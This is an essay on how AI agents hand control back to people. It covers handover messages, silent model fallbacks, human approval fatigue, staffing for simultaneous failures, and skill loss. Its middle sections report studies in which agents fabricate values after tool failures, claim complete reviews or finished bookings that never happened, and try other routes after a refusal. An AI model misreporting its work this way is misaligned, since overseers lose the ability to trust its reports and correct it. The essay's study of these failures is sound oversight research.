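Rayo and colleagues found similar problems when they re-analysed 18 aviation incidents and accidents, as summarised in *When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate* (Woods, 2025). They found that changes in the automation can be hidden from crews or poorly communicated, and that too many alerts can obscure the critical one. Crews may also be unsure which system has authority over which function. The summary gives no frequencies for these problems.

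### What the message should contain

The gaps on flight 447 suggest six things that people need to know after a reversion.

| What people need to know | What the crew of flight 447 had | What might have helped |
|---|---|---|
| What no longer works | Autopilot and automatic thrust off, "PROT LOST" | Which protections had gone |
| Why | Nothing | "Speed readings unreliable" |
| What still works | Nothing | A note that the aircraft would nearly hold its height without large stick movements |
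| The present state | Speeds that came and went, and no display of the angle of attack | The angle of attack |
| What to do | No message that led to the right procedure | The name of the procedure |
| By when | A stall warning that stopped during the stall | A warning that lasted as long as the stall |

People also need to know why there is no warning. When the stall warning stopped, the crew could not tell whether the stall had ended or the computers had lost the data. The maintenance agent's operators would have the same problem if their alert screen stayed empty because monitoring data had stopped arriving. The screen should show the age of the last reading, and a separate service should page an engineer if no reading arrives for several minutes.

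An employee who takes over from an agent usually needs a longer message than a pilot does, because nobody has taught her a short name for the situation. But a long message can make the urgent part easy to miss, so it should start with the deadline.

### Two messages about one migration

Suppose that the agent moving the online shop's database has already switched the website to the new database when the warehouse program refuses its password. It is 3:10, the shop opens at 6:00, and going back to the old database takes 90 minutes. A poor handover message might read:

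> The migration is nearly complete. I transferred all the data but ran into an issue with the remaining connections. Could you review and complete the final steps when convenient?

Each sentence may be accurate as far as it goes, and an engineer who reads the message half asleep will probably leave it until morning. By then the shop has opened, with the website writing orders to one database and the warehouse recording stock in the other. A better message would be:

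> To the on-call database engineer: please choose by 4:30 how the shop will open. Reply now to accept this task.
>
> - Lost: The agent can't connect the warehouse program to the new database.
> - Cause: The warehouse program refused the agent's password four times between 3:02 and 3:10. The reason is unknown.
> - Still working: Both databases are running, and the agent can read both.
> - State: The website uses the new database and the warehouse uses the old one. The shop is closed, so there are no new orders. The row counts match. Nobody has checked the prices.
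> - Choices: Connect the warehouse by hand (page 4 of the plan, about 20 minutes) or run the restore program (90 minutes).
> - Deadline: The restore must start by 4:30. If nobody replies by 4:20, it will start automatically.

This takes about half a minute to read. It says the reason for the refusal is unknown, which is more useful than a confident guess. It also says nobody has checked the prices, so the engineer won't assume from the matching row counts that the data is correct.

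### Losses that nobody announces

An agent can also lose a capability and keep working, and the user may get no message about it. For example, a weaker model may answer in place of the one the user chose, or the same model may deliberately give weaker answers.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a restriction on requests for help developing leading language models. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, the company had written that the answers' lower quality "will not be visible to the user". Critics objected that researchers could not benchmark such a model properly and that silent changes made any Anthropic release hard to trust. Anthropic soon changed the policy, telling Fortune (2026) that it had made the wrong tradeoff and warning that users might see more false positives while it refined its classifiers.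 The programmer Simon Willison quotes the new policy, under which flagged requests visibly fall back to the less capable Opus 4.8.

Silence about a restriction harms honest users, because they can't allow for a loss they don't know about. The argument for silence is that a notice also helps people trying to get round the restriction.

Anthropic's own apps now announce such switches with a notice and a label naming the model that wrote the answer, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*. The weaker model stays selected for the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Users can choose to have the conversation pause instead of switching models. The notice is especially useful because text the user never typed, such as a web page or file the model read, can cause the switch. However, a model's name is a poor description of what has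 been lost, because few users know which tasks Opus 4.8 does worse than its successors. Pilots, by contrast, study what alternate law lacks.

Companies that connect their own software to the models must turn on automatic fallback themselves. Without it, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a refused request comes back as a normal response with a code that marks the refusal. Software that checks only for errors would treat an empty answer as a success.

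With fallback on, each response names the model that answered. When one model declines and another takes over, a separate switch entry records both models and the category of the refusal. For about an hour afterwards, requests in the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model. Those responses still name the model but have no switch entry, because no model declined. A company that searches only for switch entries might record one switch and miss the next 40 answers from the weaker model. Its customers will see none of this unless its software shows them.

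The switch can also lose context. If the first model declines partway through an answer that the user sees as it is written, the second model gets the text so far but not the first model's reasoning or unfinished tool calls. If the software was waiting for the whole answer, the second model gets none of it.

Long sessions also lose context. When the software condenses earlier messages, an instruction such as "don't push" can disappear, and the agent may have no way to notice. The software could notify the user whenever it condenses messages and list the instructions it kept.

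A tool's failure can go unnoticed if the model answers from memory, as happened in the unit-conversion run that Iannillo and colleagues describe. If the refund desk's currency lookup failed and the model supplied last year's exchange rate, the customer would get a plausible but wrong refund.

### Whether agents report their own failures

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) measures how often agents cover up a tool's failure, either by stating a value the tool never returned or by making up an excuse for not giving one. They did so in 10% of cases with some prompts and up to 25% with others. The most important factor was whether the tool's reply indicated that it had failed. Agents that received a clear error reported it honestly.

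Like the crew of flight 447, those agents had to work out what had gone wrong from its effects. None of the nine production prompts that the paper audits has instructions for a failed tool. Adding one sentence that named a failure state cut dishonest answers about tenfold, and the same sentence worked unchanged in three other agent frameworks. It makes the agent leave a flag in its answer, and an ordinary program can search for that flag and trigger a reversion.

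A clear error message doesn't help if the agent skips part of the work. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, in which the agent claimed a complete review or failed to mention the gap. Agents were also more likely to miss planted defects in runs with such reports than in runs where they opened every file. A program could catch the omission by comparing the list of required files with a log of the files the agent opened.

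*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares agents' claims with the state of a database after tasks in personal apps. Among agents that explicitly signalled completion, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. False claims were more common on easier tasks, where agents explored briefly and then said they had finished.

A false report can also lead to further actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes a flight-booking agent that claimed to see the reservation page without having taken the snapshot that would have shown it. The agent then added both flights to the user's calendar and told the user that the booking was complete, although it had never verified this.

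These results are mostly about reports at the end of a task. An agent may be more candid in a handover, because by stopping it has already admitted that something is wrong. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) offers a design that could test this. Its benchmark gives a model a fixed record of a failed tool call and compares the model's report with that record, so the model's skill at choosing tools or recovering from errors doesn't affect the result. A test of handovers could similarly freeze the database migration at 3:10 and compare each agent's message with the real connections.

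### Who should write the message

Better prompts can't fully solve the problem, because the agent that writes the handover may be the part that has failed. If it converted the shop's prices twice by mistake, it will probably report only that it converted them.

A second model could read the transcript and write the message instead, but it may be misled by the agent's own account. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, models acting as judges treated confident closing messages as evidence of success. On the personal-app tasks, where agents wrote no closing message, the best judge had an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than guessing. The judges tended to mistake long, complicated sequences of actions for success.

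Judges did better in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, where they could compare specific requirements with the tool calls. One judge detected that an agent had written an email about an attached handbook without attaching it. A model judge is probably more reliable when answering a narrow question, and many narrow questions can be answered without a model.

An ordinary program could write most of the better migration message. It could read the warehouse program's log to find when that program refused the password, query each program to find which database it is using, and take the choices and the deadline from a plan that engineers wrote before the migration. The agent may still have useful information, such as why it switched the website first, but the message should label this as the agent's account.

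The records have to come from outside the agent, and the agent must not be able to change them. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's model-testing software, Inspect, records which model produced each response, according to the institute's *Fallbacks*, so testers don't depend on the model to mention a switch.

People would not find a mistake such as the double price conversion from the logs alone. But if the plan lists the checks needed after the move, such as comparing 100 prices with the old database, the program can report which checks nobody has run.

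## What a person can do when control arrives

The on-call engineer can read the better of the two migration messages in half a minute, but reading it doesn't prepare her to act. At 3:10 in the morning she has 80 minutes before the restore must start. She hasn't followed the migration, she was probably asleep, and she may not have moved a database by hand for two years. Whether she succeeds depends on how much time is left, what she knows about the situation, how well she can concentrate and how much skill she still has.

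### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge (1983) described this problem before the A320 flew. *Ironies of Automation* discusses industrial plants where operators monitor an automatic system and take over when it fails. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators, who therefore get the hardest cases and the least practice. Experienced operators may lose their skill after years of monitoring. When they take over, their clumsy corrections can make the plant swing around its target, and they can't easily tell whether they or the fault caused the swings. They also take over only when something is already wrong, which requires more skill than normal operation.

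Operators who run a plant by hand keep in mind what it is likely to do next, such as which tank will fill, and what they will do then. This picture takes time to build, and Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A person who has to act before building it has very little information to go on.

Watching more closely doesn't solve the problem. Bainbridge cites experiments from around 1950 showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much either, because people can copy down numbers without noticing what they are.

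Bainbridge also objects to computers that degrade gracefully. A controller that compensates for a growing fault hides the fault until it is beyond control, so she wants automatic systems to fail obviously. Stepped reversion avoids this problem only if people notice each step. If the maintenance agent works around a failing disk for a week without alerting the engineer and then hands over control, the engineer has to deal with a worse fault without having seen how it developed.

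Bainbridge's paper argues from older studies and did not measure handovers. Later researchers, including Endsley and Kiris in 1995, studied the "out-of-the-loop performance problem", in which people supervising a highly automated system understand its state less well and intervene less effectively. Htin, in *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, gives the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air flight 182 as an example. The automatic control of engine power malfunctioned, and the pilots did not check the engine instruments for several minutes and failed to recover the aircraft when the autopilot disconnected. The crew of Air France flight 447 had about a minute between the reversion and the stall.

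### Supervising an agent that makes hidden mistakes

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues tested how well people supervise a coding agent. Thirty-six people who knew some Python each used the agent for six short tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the automatic checks in two, and passed the checks but contained a defect in the other two. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions.

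Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did some checking beyond what the experiment required, but much of it could not have revealed the defect. In one task, the code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them from a customer's bill. Rerunning the supplied example might not have exposed this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would have, because the code would have shown a balance when the correct one was zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it.

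Programming skill helped people fix the hidden defects. Beginners fixed 17% of them, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A company choosing who receives control should therefore probably prefer someone who knows databases to someone who knows the agent.

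A visible failure may make people more careful, but not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds, a reversion alert makes people more attentive only for a short time, so the handover should present the most important decision first.

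### How long unfinished work takes to understand

Participants who fixed a hidden defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. The task involved a single function with a clear list of requirements. An agent that stops halfway through a large change may leave edits in 30 files and no list of the remaining work.

Developers find such work tiring to check. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of ten kinds of supervision, the two most often rated very or extremely demanding were understanding and reviewing code the developers had not written (59%) and tracking changes across files and sessions (58%). Sixty-nine per cent agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents' output. According to Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic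 systems in practice*, some developers treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code is correct. They would have missed every hidden defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, because the defective code passed its tests.

A person can be present while an agent works and still not understand the result. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), some people built a web page with an agent that wrote the code, and others used a chatbot but had to write the code themselves. Everyone then extended their own code without the agent. The agent's users did better overall because they started from more accurate code, but they did worse once the researchers adjusted for that accuracy. Novices with the agent submitted code as accurate as the experts' but understood less of it. People understood the code better when the agent had written it simply, so the agent's style affects how easily someone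 can take over.

Few experiments have timed people taking over an agent's half-finished task. *Handoff Debt* (2026) examines the effort needed to rediscover interrupted work, but when another agent takes over rather than a person. It finds that a full log of the first agent's actions is informative but can grow without limit, and it recommends compact handover notes as a practical compromise. People may need such notes even more because they read more slowly than agents.

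Designers can still work out whether a handover leaves enough time. If a person needs *t*ₙ minutes to notice the message and log in, *t*ᵤ to understand the situation and *t*ₐ to try a repair, the handover must come at least

*t*ₙ + *t*ᵤ + *t*ₐ

minutes before the last moment at which the fallback can start. Suppose the engineer takes 15 minutes to get to her computer, 30 to understand the migration and 20 to connect the warehouse by hand. That makes 65 minutes, and she has 80, so she can try the repair and still start the restore by 4:30 if it fails. If the agent had spent another 20 minutes retrying the password, she would have had only 60, too little to try the repair safely.

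The calculation is the same as for the robot near the wall, except that the delay before any useful action is 45 minutes instead of 0.2 seconds. A trigger that hands control to a person must therefore act much earlier than one that hands it to a program. When a failure leaves only seconds to respond, Bainbridge advises building a reliable automatic response, or not building the plant at all if that is impossible and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable.

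### One dangerous command among many safe ones

Approving an agent's actions one at a time seems to require less of a person than taking over a task. Anthropic tested how well people do this before making auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not which behaviour it measured. They worked in a test environment and approved or refused the agent's requests. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

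The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. People who have answered many similar requests tend to stop reading them, which researchers call approval fatigue.

The overlap between the two checks is just as striking:

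| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The classifier missed 116 commands, and the testers would have caught about 16 of them if their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's. They caught six, so the commands the classifier missed were probably harder for people too.

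Anthropic sells Claude Code and had an interest in showing that auto mode was safe. The testers weren't working on their own code. A developer whose own files are at risk might read more carefully, and would know which files matter. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. Anthropic also doesn't report how often the testers refused harmless commands, which matters because a tester who refused every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

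Anthropic's data from real use suggest the same thing, but the evidence is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. A model graded the harm. Users also chose their own modes, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

In an independent experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. People who reviewed every action individually blocked 59.6% of the seven, compared with the earlier 13.6%. But they answered only 18 requests, more than a third of which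 deserved a refusal, and an everyday description such as "buy a $25 lounge pass" is easier to judge than a shell command. The difference is therefore little evidence of which group was more careful, but the result does suggest that people can be useful reviewers when requests are few, readable and often wrong.

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of their agents' code still often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not significant. Developers of safety-critical systems reported approving actions this way more than others did for six of the seven kinds of action, and so did developers who gave their agents more autonomy. These are self-reports from volunteers, but they suggest that developers may review actions least closely where agents have the most freedom.

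### Plans, changes and single commands

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. The same people can evidently refuse, so the form of the question probably affects their answer.

A user may reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, and a plan is easy to change before the work starts. But a plan shows the goal, the method and the order of the steps, which a person needs to know in order to disagree. A command such as "python3 setup.py" shows almost none of this, because its effects depend on what is in the file. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) uses this example in a study of 290 reports about agents and users' files. User review contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of those, the user had allowed actions without prompts, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative.

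*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) compares approval designs across agent products. Plans and previews of file changes give people the most information, but most approval requests in real products show a raw command on a single line. Wu and colleagues found that developers who inspected the exact changes to their code were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets without a close look.

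Bainbridge argued that a person can't check every decision made by a faster computer, but may be able to judge at a higher level whether its decisions are acceptable. A plan allows that kind of judgement. After a reversion, the maintenance agent should therefore send one plan that lists the servers, the changes and how to undo them, instead of 40 separate requests to restart, patch and resize servers. The gateway should refuse anything outside the approved plan.

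The person also needs more options than yes and no. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They recommend letting users distinguish between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. Otherwise, an agent that is refused permission to restart a server might try to achieve the same thing by shutting down the server's network connection. They also warn against treating repeated approvals as a lasting preference, since they may only show that the user is tired. If an agent earned more authority through approvals given at the end of a long day, that authority would be based on the least reliable approvals.

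### When the lower mode has the weaker check

Claude Code returns to manual approval after its classifier blocks three actions in a row, which formally gives the agent less authority. But in Anthropic's study, the classifier let through 11 of every 100 dangerous commands, while human testers let through 86, and those who had already answered 50 requests let through 95. If those rates applied after a fallback, a dangerous command would be about eight times as likely to run under manual approval as under the classifier.

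The real difference is probably smaller at first. A user who has just seen three blocked actions has reason to be suspicious, like the participants who had just seen code fail its checks. But most blocks are probably false alarms, and a user who investigates several and finds nothing wrong may soon stop looking. Leaving auto mode altogether also restores any broad rules the user has for running commands without a prompt. In June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had such rules.

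Handing over control at the right moments doesn't ensure that people reject actions that go too far. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model approved eight routine actions and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. Users still approved those seven 46% of the time. In another version, people wrote their own rules in advance and could choose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each kind of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant asked about an action that went too far, they approved it 67% of the time. Yan recruited some of this group later, and the rules affected which requests people saw, so the cause of the higher rate is uncertain. Still, "ask" was a much weaker limit than "never", which blocked every action it covered.

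Designers usually order a ladder's modes by what the agent may do, but they also need to compare how likely each mode is to stop a harmful action. Adding a person while keeping the automated check limits the agent further and makes a harmful action more likely to be stopped, but replacing the check with a person may not do both. If an automated reviewer examines the maintenance agent's changes at the Reversible level, it should keep doing so at Approval. If the only engineer on call has already answered 60 requests that night, the agent should go to Read-only, where safety doesn't depend on her attention.

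Htin argues that laws can require a person to be present without ensuring that the person can do the job. He cites the EU's AI Act, which requires people to oversee high-risk systems, and a proposed Californian law that would require human approval before AI acts on critical infrastructure. The person may then mostly serve to take the blame, as he argues happened to the safety driver of the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018.

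### Where a person is still worth asking

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems, which customers depend on. A classifier has access to the conversation and the configuration files. An engineer may also know that the payroll runs on a certain server on the last Friday of the month, or that a customer has agreed to a two-hour outage on Sunday. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) says that human oversight adds context, preferences, expertise and the ability to adapt when requirements change. The planted commands in Anthropic's study were dangerous in almost any company, so the study didn't test this kind of local knowledge.

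Developers seem to want their attention used this way. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% wanted the agent to check in before it changes critical, production or security-sensitive code. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users increasingly let the agent run without approving each step, but interrupt it more often when something looks wrong.

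Engineers can review fewer requests without spending less time on review. The people who approved every action in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each. At that rate, 200 requests a day take about 27 minutes. An engineer could spend the same time reading two plans for 13 minutes each, longer than successful participants needed to find and fix a hidden defect in one function. Htin suggests another way to keep reviewers from simply agreeing, which is to have them record their own judgement before they see the machine's. For example, an engineer could write down which servers she expects the agent's plan to change before she opens it.

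Bainbridge concludes that people can be impressive problem solvers when they aren't under time pressure, but are less effective when they are. The shop's engineer could review the migration plan at three in the afternoon and ask why it converts prices from dollars to cents in two places. At 3:10 in the morning, with the warehouse disconnected, she is unlikely to look at the prices.

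## Keeping an organisation able to run without its AI

The shop's engineer has one failed migration to deal with. A company with 200 agents needs enough people to take the handovers on an ordinary day, and it also has to decide what happens if all 200 stop at once.

### How many people 200 agents need

Suppose each of 200 agents hands over a case once every two hours, and a person needs six minutes to deal with it. The agents then produce 100 cases an hour, which take 600 minutes of work, enough to keep 10 people constantly busy. Ten people aren't enough, though, because cases arrive irregularly. Whenever they run out of cases, they lose working time they can't make up later, and the queue eventually grows without limit.

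Telephone engineers worked out the waiting times for this kind of problem a century ago. Let *a* be the number of people the work would fully occupy, here 10, and let *c* be the number on duty. If cases arrive independently and their lengths vary at random in the way the theory assumes, the probability that a case has to wait is

*X* / (1 + *a* + *a*²/2! + … + *a*ᶜ⁻¹/(*c* − 1)! + *X*), where *X* = (*a*ᶜ/*c*!) × *c*/(*c* − *a*).

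The average wait over all cases is this probability multiplied by 6/(*c* − *a*) minutes. With 12 people, the probability is 45% and the average wait is 0.45 × 6/2 = 1.35 minutes, or 81 seconds.

| People on duty | Cases that wait | Average wait over all cases | Time to clear 200 cases that arrive together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nearly all, in the long run | Grows without limit | 120 minutes |
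| 11 | 68% | 4.1 minutes | 109 minutes |
| 12 | 45% | 81 seconds | 100 minutes |
| 15 | 10% | 7 seconds | 80 minutes |
| 80 | Almost none | Almost zero | 15 minutes |

The last column applies if all the agents use one model and that model fails. The 200 cases require 1,200 minutes of work, which 12 people can finish in 100 minutes, and the average case waits about 47 minutes. Increasing the staff from 12 to 15 cuts ordinary waiting by more than nine-tenths, but it cuts the time needed to clear the cases from a simultaneous failure by only a fifth.

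Even 100 minutes is optimistic. In an ordinary handover, the person may only have to answer a question before the agent carries on, but if the model has failed, the person has to finish the job. If that takes 30 minutes a case, 12 people would need more than eight hours, and new work would keep arriving in the meantime.

The order in which people take the cases matters a great deal when so many arrive together. If 24 of the 200 have a deadline within 15 minutes and the software puts those first, 12 people can finish them all in 12 minutes. If people take cases at random, they will finish only about three of the urgent ones in that time. Agents whose work can safely wait should therefore hold, and the software that sorts the queue must not depend on the failed model.

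### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the taxis crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many taxis asked for confirmation at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. Waymo then paused the service and told the cars to pull over.

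The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that more than 1,500 of the taxis stalled at intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three taxis got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire.

The staffing formula fails here because it assumes that requests for help arrive independently, whereas a single power cut led a large part of the fleet to request help. Waymo says it adopted the confirmation requests early in its deployment, out of caution, and that they worked in smaller outages. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars.

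Some stalled taxis were also blocking others, so clearing the jam could require moving particular cars first, according to a post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. A person who answered requests in order of arrival might tell a car to proceed when it had nowhere to go. The surge also delayed answers on the hotline for police and firefighters, where staff could have learned which cars to move first.

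Waymo told the city's supervisors that it had since introduced a system for ranking problems by urgency and trained more hotline staff. It is also giving the cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark intersections more decisively. That should reduce the number of requests, because one update sent to the whole fleet can replace thousands of separate answers, but it also means that people will confirm fewer crossings. Waymo declined to tell the supervisors how many remote operators it has for each car, so outsiders can't check whether it could handle another surge.

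### When the AI service goes down

An outage at an AI company can force every customer to revert at the same time. Hindustan Times' *Claude suffers two outages in one day* describes two at Anthropic on 13 November 2026. In the first, which took two hours to resolve, users had trouble logging in to Claude's website and Claude Code. The second began 71 minutes later and lasted two and a half hours. It degraded both services and the interface companies use to connect their own software to Claude, and also affected Anthropic's managed agents.

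Microsoft 365 also had an outage that day, which disrupted Outlook and Teams. Anthropic has not blamed its own problems on that outage, but a company that planned to organise manual work over Teams could have lost both its agents and its way of calling people together on the same afternoon.

Kanchwala reports in *Claude Was Down For Thousands, Including Users In India* that another outage, on 24 August, raised error rates on several of Anthropic's models. A customer who used one Claude model as the fallback for another might therefore have had trouble with both.

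### Do people lose the skill?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI software can mark possible growths on the screen. Doctors look especially for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, and a common measure of their performance is the share of examinations in which they find at least one.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95%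 confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The doctors may have become less attentive without the software, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, but the patients changed too. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of examinations, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex but had no record of how long each doctor spent looking. Zhou (2025), reviewing the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the time spent looking could have affected detection considerably.

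Another figure in the study makes skill loss less certain. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, also below the 28.4% they had found without it earlier. That difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. But AI raised detection in many trials, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find.

A newer trial found no loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* reports how often the doctors found a growth of at least five millimetres. Experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before the period with AI and 27.2% after it. For inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but almost all of that increase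 disappeared when the researchers adjusted for which doctors had done the examinations.

The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss like the one in Poland, because its confidence interval for experienced doctors is compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, and one did only 14. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), is somewhat more reassuring. At a hospital with AI in half of its examination rooms, detection in the other rooms did not decline over three years.

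In all three studies, the doctors still held the instrument and watched the screen. When AI runs an organisation's work, it does the whole task, so employees may get no practice and new ones may never learn. These studies can't show how much skill would be lost. Yuichi Mori, who worked on the Polish and Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is no established solution to deskilling.

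### How airlines keep pilots in practice

Airlines have dealt with this problem for longer. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration reported an increase in manual handling errors and asked airlines to let pilots fly by hand when the workload is low. Since 2019, US rules have required airline pilots to practise hand-flown departures and arrivals in a simulator, and to practise handling the loss of reliable airspeed readings, the failure that began the Air France flight 447 accident. A pilot who has not made three take-offs and landings in the past 90 days has to requalify before flying passengers again.

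Practising the movements of a manual task may not be enough to stay able to do it. Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014). The pilots' control of the aircraft was rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. Similarly, an engineer who returns to manual work may remember the commands but struggle to work out which server is causing the fault.

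The refund desk could keep its employees in practice by giving them some ordinary claims every day. Suppose it receives 2,400 claims in an eight-hour day. If 12 employees decide 5% of them by hand, each handles 10, which takes an hour. This takes 12 hours of work a day in total, the equivalent of one and a half full-time employees. The employees should decide before they see the AI system's answer, so that they practise judging the claim as well as filling in the form. Comparing the two answers would also expose some of the system's mistakes.

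### What a working fallback needs

The refund desk's plan should name the person who can order the AI systems off, and a deputy for nights and holidays. The employees who would take over need to know that this is their job, and each needs an account that can look up orders and issue refunds. If the security team removes permissions that go unused for 90 days, employees who haven't had to take over in that time will be unable to do the work. The instructions have to match the current screens and refund policy, and employees need a copy they can open without the AI service or the company's network.

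The plan must also specify how much less the desk will do. At six minutes a claim, 12 employees can decide 120 claims an hour, but 300 arrive. Trying to give normal service would leave random customers waiting. The desk could instead promise same-day refunds for small, recent purchases, which can be approved using fixed rules, and a reply within two working days for everything else.

A timed drill shows whether these figures are realistic. The company could switch off the AI systems for two hours on an ordinary weekday, without telling the employees the hour in advance. It could then measure how long they take to decide the first claim, how many claims they decide per hour and how many decisions are wrong. It should also record who took part, because a drill with the three most experienced employees is weak evidence of how the other nine would perform.

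Suppose the employees take 10 minutes a claim in the drill instead of six, so together they decide 72 an hour. During an outage of four and a half hours, the combined length of Anthropic's two on 13 November, 1,350 claims would arrive. If the fixed rules can decide 60% of them, 540 are left for the employees, who finish 324 during the outage. The remaining 216 would take another three hours, which is within the two-day promise. Without the fixed rules, 1,026 claims would remain, and the employees would need more than 14 working hours to clear them, even if the AI systems handled all the new claims from then on.

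A two-hour drill won't reveal everything that goes wrong in a longer outage. By the second day, employees are tired and the usual work they put off has become urgent. The company could occasionally run a longer drill on a small share of the claims, so that few customers have to wait.

### Why the fallback decays

Better AI can make a simultaneous failure worse. If each of the 200 agents improved enough to hand over a case every 20 hours instead of every two, the cases would fill one person's time. With three people on duty, only about 9% of cases would wait, so a manager looking at the queue would have good reason to move the other nine people to different jobs. But if the shared model then failed, three people would need 400 minutes to clear the 200 cases, while 12 would need 100.

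The people who know how to do the job manually also leave. If a fifth of them leave each year and nobody trains replacements, about half are left after three years (0.8³ ≈ 51%).

These losses are easy to overlook because they show only during an outage, while the savings appear in every month's accounts. A drill interrupts work and may embarrass the manager who runs it. If employees do badly, the company may decide that manual work is hopeless and pay for a second AI supplier instead. A second supplier can help only if the two don't fail together. Bainbridge concluded instead that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in operator training.

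A company could resist this decay by keeping enough people trained to cope if all the agents handed over their work at once. It would decide how long the work can safely wait, calculate how many people could clear it in that time, and keep at least that many trained, even if most of them normally do something else. If all 200 cases must be finished within an hour and each takes six minutes, the company needs 20 trained people, however rarely the agents ask for help.

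### What the rules require

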